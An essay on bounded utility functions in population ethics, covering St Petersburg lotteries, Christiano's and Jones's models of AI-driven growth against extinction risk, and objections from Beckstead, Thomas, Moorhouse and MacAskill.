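Goodsell's axioms allow one person to favour faster expansion and another to favour safer survival because they place no upper or lower limit on utility. With a ceiling and a floor on utility, every lottery has a finite expected utility, so ordinary expected utility theory can rank them all. Christiano favours a solution of this kind. But twice as many happy lives are then not always twice as good, and the ranking can depend on where we set the limits.

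### A ceiling and a floor

A simple bounded utility function for a population of N happy lives is

N / (N + K)

where K is the population that takes us halfway to the maximum. If K is 1 trillion, then 1 trillion lives have a utility of 0.5, 2 trillion have 0.67, 8 trillion have 0.89 and 1,000 trillion have 0.999. For miserable lives we can use the same formula with a minus sign, so that no future is worse than −1.

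A St Petersburg lottery with prizes of 2, 4, 8, … trillion happy lives now has an expected utility of

1/3 + 1/5 + 1/9 + 1/17 + … ≈ 0.76

which makes it as good as about 3.2 trillion lives for certain. A 99% chance of playing is worth 0.757 and a 1% chance is worth 0.008, so they no longer tie. Doubling the prizes and halving the chance of playing, which once looked neutral, cuts the expected utility to 0.43. If the prizes alternate between happy and miserable lives, the total is about 0.21 in whatever order we add the terms.

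Someone with this utility function can keep dominance and transitivity because she doesn't meet Christiano's other condition, that for any outcome there is another good enough to be preferable even at half the probability. Once there are K lives, she won't accept an even chance of extinction for any larger population, since that gamble is always worth less than 0.5.

To avoid the problem, a utility function must be bounded below as well as above. If misery could be arbitrarily bad, a St Petersburg lottery over miserable lives would have an expected utility of minus infinity, and so would any action with a nonzero chance of leading to that lottery.

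Diminishing returns do not guarantee that utility is bounded. As Beckstead and Thomas note, each extra unit of a good can add less utility than the one before while the total still grows without limit. Logarithmic utility is an example, and it gives Menger's version of the lottery, with its faster-growing prizes, infinite expected utility.

### Speed and survival under a ceiling

Action A speeds up the settlement of space by a year, and action B raises the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points. If K is 10^50, the population of the default future, then that future has a utility of 0.5, and the three larger futures have utilities of almost exactly 1. The average utility under the earlier probabilities is 0.63, so B raises expected utility by 0.001 × 0.63 = 0.00063.

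A gains much less than B. In the future with exponential returns, A doubles a population of 10^250, but this raises utility by only about 5 × 10^-201. Nearly all of A's benefit, about 2 × 10^-10, comes from a slightly larger population in the default future. B's benefit is more than 3 million times as large.

Larger futures no longer reverse the ranking. Adding a 0.1% chance of 10^450 lives raises A's gain by less than 10^-400. But the ranking depends on K.

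| K | Utility gained from A | Utility gained from B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^50 | 1.9 × 10^-10 | 0.00063 | B |
| 10^150 | 1.3 × 10^-11 | 0.00024 | B |
| 10^250 | 0.0017 | 0.00021 | A |
| 10^350 | 5 × 10^-11 | 0.0001 | B |

A has the higher expected utility when K is 10^250, because doubling the population then raises utility from one half to two thirds of its maximum. Anyone who adopts this formula has to choose K, and there is no basis for that choice in physics or decision theory.

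Christiano's own preference avoids that choice. He compared a universe of size 10^20 with an equally simple one of size 10^30. He thought he might care twice as much about what happens in the larger one, or hardly any more, but certainly not 10^10 times as much. Within a single universe, though, he thought twice as much flourishing was close to twice as good. So we should weight each possible universe roughly by its probability, without multiplying by its size.

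To apply this to A and B, suppose the value of a future is the share it achieves of what is possible in its universe. In the 1% case with exponential returns, starting a year late means we achieve only half of what we could have. Speed is then worth 1% × 50%, or 0.5 percentage points. In the other cases, a year's delay loses about a billionth of the total, which we can ignore. Improving survival is worth about 0.1 points, so speed is worth about five times as much.

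This answer is also stable, and it depends on a probability that people could sensibly argue about. Survival becomes the better choice if the chance of exponential returns is below 0.2%. When utility was linear in population and we left out the vast universe, that chance had to be below about 5 in 10^105.

Both answers are coherent. They differ because 10^250 lives are already almost as good as possible under the formula with K = 10^50, so another 10^250 add almost no value. On Christiano's view, losing half of what a universe could contain is a serious loss however large the universe is. He was less sure of this part of his view, and thought we were more likely to give up the idea that value is nearly linear within a universe than the idea that a universe's importance grows much more slowly than its size.

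His view also has the odd consequence that each life counts for less in a larger universe. If we take the shares literally, 10^50 happy lives in a universe with no room for more are better than 10^60 in a universe with room for 10^62. Soares found it counterintuitive to care less about a life because the universe around it is larger. He could imagine a universe gaining no further value once it contained every distinct kind of flourishing civilisation, but was unsure whether an exact copy of some happy people was worth as much as the original or almost nothing. Christiano wasn't drawn to counting only distinct experiences, and thought every precise version he knew of had crazy consequences.

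### A ceiling on consumption

Economists often use bounded utility functions, but the bound usually applies to the benefit one person gets from consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model has a bound of this kind. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) shows how much such a bound can matter when a society weighs growth from AI against the risk of extinction.

Jones's simplest model assumes, for illustration, that using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance each year that everyone dies. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption ($250,000 compared with $40,000). In the model, continuing to use the AI is worth the risk until that ratio reaches ten, because a 1% risk of losing something worth ten years' consumption then cancels the 10% gain.

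If utility is logarithmic, the ratio rises by 1 each time consumption is multiplied by about 2.7. Getting from six to ten therefore requires consumption to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years. If utility is instead 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and equals 1 today, then utility is 6 today and always stays below 7. The ratio is then 7c − 1, which reaches ten when consumption has risen by only 57%.

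| Utility of consumption | Years of using AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Bounded (7 − 1/c) | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| Bounded, levelling off faster | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should stop at once in all three cases.

Jones also considers an AI that makes consumption infinite immediately but carries a one-time risk of extinction. With logarithmic utility, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. With the first bounded function, the highest acceptable risk is 7.1%, because infinite consumption only raises utility from 6 to 7, and ordinary growth would have brought part of that gain anyway. If the AI also halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises to about 30%. Longer lives and a lower risk of extinction both give people more years, so the bound on utility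 from consumption doesn't reduce the value of either.

A bound on the utility each person gets from consumption doesn't bound the value of a population, because Jones adds up everyone's utility. Twice as many people with the same consumption are still twice as good. In one of his examples, a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live, which doubles the population. A utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for this, and up to a 99.9% risk for a population 1,000 times as large. A St Petersburg lottery over population therefore still has infinite expected value, however quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls for each person.

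### Caution near the ceiling

A ceiling on the value of population makes a person timid, so she eventually turns down even excellent trades. Beckstead and Thomas give an extreme example. Suppose 10^10 extra years of happy life would take someone very close to the maximum, and a fair coin decides what she gets.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious option | 10^10 years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
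| Bold option | 10^80 years of happy life | 2 hours of misery |

The bold option offers 10^70 times as many happy years on heads, but the extra years add almost nothing to her utility. The second hour of misery matters more, so she chooses the cautious option.

A floor on utility has the opposite effect. Suppose that 10^10 people suffering for a year would bring utility close to its minimum, and that we must choose between two options whose outcomes depend on a coin toss. On heads, the first option makes 10^10 people suffer for a year and the second makes 10^80 people suffer for a year. On tails, the first gives someone one enjoyable day and the second gives them two. The additional suffering barely changes utility, so someone with this utility function would choose the second option for one extra enjoyable day. Beckstead and Thomas think this is even worse than excessive caution, and it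 is hard to disagree. The floor is the least attractive part of the proposal, but expected utilities may not be finite without it.

In their next example, nobody has to give up a large prize. A raffle ticket has a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An improved machine saves 10,000 lives but has a 1% chance of malfunctioning, in which case it saves 999. A further improvement saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it malfunctions, and so on. If the ticket wins, each change almost certainly saves ten times as many people, and at worst it saves one fewer. After 1,000 changes, the machine saves 10^1003 people when it works and nobody when it malfunctions. A timid person must reject at least one change in a series like this.

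If nobody else exists, the formula with K = 10^50 accepts the first 99 changes and rejects the hundredth. The hundredth change would increase the number of people saved from 10^102 to 10^103, but reduce the number saved after a malfunction from 901 to 900. The formula rejects it because one more life adds far more utility to a tiny population than 9 × 10^102 more lives add to an enormous one.

A commenter in an online discussion worried about an AI with bounded utility that learns the universe is much larger than anyone thought. It might already have 99.999% of the achievable utility and see no reason to expand further or live longer. Someone replied that expanding could make what it already has more secure. That is a good answer when expansion is safe, but the AI will refuse to expand if doing so carries more than a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing everything, however large the universe is.

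### Lives we can't affect

If utility has an upper bound, the value of helping people depends on how many other people there are. Beckstead and Thomas find this deeply implausible. Greatly improving the lives of a billion people in extreme poverty shouldn't become trivial just because things have gone very well in other galaxies.

The number of people we can't affect can also change which action is best. Suppose K is still 10^50 and we are certain that 10^300 happy lives exist in places that neither A nor B can affect. The future we can reach will add at most about 10^250 lives, and the utility curve is almost a straight line over such a relatively small range. We can therefore compare A and B by their expected numbers of lives. This makes A better by a factor of about 1,000, as it was when utility was linear and we excluded the people we couldn't affect. If nobody lives in those distant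 places, B is better by a factor of millions.

Now suppose we think there is only a one in 10^200 chance that the distant people don't exist. B is again better, because our actions affect utility so much more if we are alone. So a tiny probability can still determine a person's choice, even if she adopted a bounded utility function to prevent that.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a more familiar version. The people of a utopia have good evidence that their ancestors lived equally good lives, but they can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the official history is true. Another would give a similar benefit to just a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. The second policy can have the higher expected utility, because if the official history is true, the world's utility is already close to its upper bound and further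 benefits add almost nothing.

### Limiting the difference we make

We could avoid this by limiting only the value of the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) compare this limit with one on the value of the whole universe in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought on how hard it would be to achieve a future close to the best possible one. They think a limit on the value of the whole universe is more natural. But the universe is probably so large that humanity can change its total value only slightly, so in practice a view with this limit treats value as linear in the resources we control.

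If we instead limit the value of the difference we make, distant lives no longer affect the calculation. The limit has to be low enough for humanity to get close to it, or value will again be roughly linear over the range that matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these views also violate stochastic dominance.

For example, suppose a distant galaxy has either no happy lives or 10 trillion, depending on a coin toss. The value of adding d trillion lives is d/(d + 1).

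| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the distant galaxy | 0 | 10 trillion |
| Lives added by option C | 4 trillion | 4 trillion |
| Lives added by option D | 15 trillion | 0 |
| Total with C | 4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Total with D | 15 trillion | 10 trillion |

D guarantees at least 10 trillion lives and gives an even chance of 15 trillion, while C gives an even chance of only 4 trillion and can't produce more than 14 trillion. So D is at least as likely as C to reach any given total and more likely to reach some, and someone who cares about how well the world goes should choose it. But if we look only at the difference we make, C is worth 0.8 and D about 0.47, so we should choose C.

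Bounded views also have to combine happiness with suffering. One way is to limit the good and the bad separately, then add them. Suppose a flourishing society around one star gets us halfway to the upper limit. If we treat good and bad alike, suffering on the same scale gets us halfway to the lower limit. Forethought's *Better Futures* applies this to a civilisation spread across 10^22 stars. If just one part in 10^22 of what the civilisation creates is bad instead of good, it achieves less than half of the possible value.

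The other way is to subtract the bad from the good first and apply the limit to what remains. Then a million galaxies of suffering, together with just enough happiness elsewhere to balance them, are as good as extinction. Adding a flourishing society around one more star turns this into a mostly great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that strange, since such a small addition shouldn't matter so much. They also doubt that there is a meaningful floor, because increasing the scale of a terrible future could always make it worse. But if there is a ceiling and no floor, a small chance of a very bad future can easily outweigh a large chance of a very good one, and extinction may look preferable to facing both chances.

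### Theories that don't add up welfare

Some theories limit the importance of population size without using a formula like N/(N + K). Average utilitarianism is the simplest. If there are limits to how good or bad one life can be, average welfare always lies between them, so its expected value is finite.

The number of future people can still matter to an average utilitarian. Suppose 10 billion people have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise their welfare to 2 or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. If nobody else ever lives, average utilitarianism favours the first option however many people the second would create. But suppose there are also 100 trillion other lives, mostly of animals in the past, with an average welfare of zero. Then creating 100 billion new people is better, because it brings the overall average to about 0.0016, while helping the existing people brings it to about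 0.0002.

Tarsney and Thomas (2022), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that many theories come to agree with one that adds up a value for each life when the population we can't affect is large enough.

| Theory | What it resembles when the unaffected population is very large |
|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | Critical-level utilitarianism, which counts a new life as good if its welfare is above some level (here, the average of the unaffected population) |
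| Variable-value views, on which extra lives matter less as the population grows | Critical-level utilitarianism, with the same level |
| Egalitarian views that subtract a penalty for inequality from total or average welfare | An additive theory, which in their two main examples gives priority to the worse off |
| Views that give less weight to better-off people, but never less than some minimum | Total utilitarianism |
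| Geometric rank-discounting, which lets that weight shrink towards zero | An extreme theory that always puts the worse off first, and isn't additive |

The results for egalitarian theories assume that the inequality penalty changes smoothly and depends only on how welfare is distributed. The required size of the unaffected population depends on the theory and the options compared.

Tarsney and Thomas are confident that the population unaffected by our choices is far larger than the present human population, because about 100 billion humans have ever lived and at least 10 trillion fish are alive today. They are less confident that it also exceeds every population we could create, but they think this is plausible because most life in the universe is probably beyond our reach.

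Their theorems compare populations of known size, not lotteries, so they don't make the average utilitarian's expected values infinite. But they weaken a common reason for leaving total utilitarianism, that it gives so much importance to the size of the future. An average utilitarian who knows that the universe is full of mediocre lives may care about extinction for much the same reasons as a total utilitarian.

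### Is the utility function up for grabs?

A total utilitarian may object to bounding her utility function because, as Yudkowsky put it, the utility function is "not up for grabs". On this view, we can correct mistakes in our beliefs or reasoning, but someone who wants more happy lives without limit shouldn't start wanting something else just to make her expected utilities converge.

Christiano replied that we should talk about preferences instead of the size of utilities, because our intuitions are about preferences. If we believe in unbounded utility mainly because the mathematics is elegant, his impossibility theorems should make the mathematics less appealing. If we have strong intuitions against any limit on utility, we have to examine those intuitions directly. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no satisfying solution exists for someone convinced that every universe is insignificant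 beside some larger one, just as there may be none for someone with circular preferences.

He had such intuitions himself. Doubling the size of the world seemed to him worth a 1% risk, but he didn't think this intuition could be trusted for worlds of every size. If the 1% risk is of extinction, the gamble is worth taking under the formula N/(N + K) only when there are fewer than 49K lives. This seems a strong reply to anyone whose intuitions come from populations she can imagine. It is weaker against a utilitarian who has an argument for adding up welfare, because that argument applies equally above and below 49K lives.

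Another participant in the discussion thought that people confuse their own preferences with their society's. On this view, a person's concern for others reaches its limit at roughly the number of people she can know, while the values a society would agree on through bargaining have a limit set by the society's size. If we mistake the society's values for our own, today's population seems an arbitrary place to stop, so we conclude that there is no limit. This account may be right about what most people want, but a utilitarian makes a claim about what is good, which may differ from what anyone wants.

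A person who is unsure whether value has a limit also has to decide how much weight to give each view. If she averages their utilities on a fixed scale, the unbounded view determines almost all of the average when futures are large enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider preventing this by scoring extinction as 0 and the best achievable future as 1 on every view. In their example, a flourishing society confined to our solar system scores 0.8 on each of two bounded views and 0.0001 on an unbounded one, so its average score is about 0.53 if she is equally confident in all three.

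But they reject this method because it depends on how large the achievable future is. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Under this method, that discovery should have cut the unbounded view's influence over choices with known effects, such as saving a particular number of lives, to less than a billionth of its previous level. Moorhouse and MacAskill call that absurd. A similar objection applies to measuring each future by its share of what is possible in its universe.
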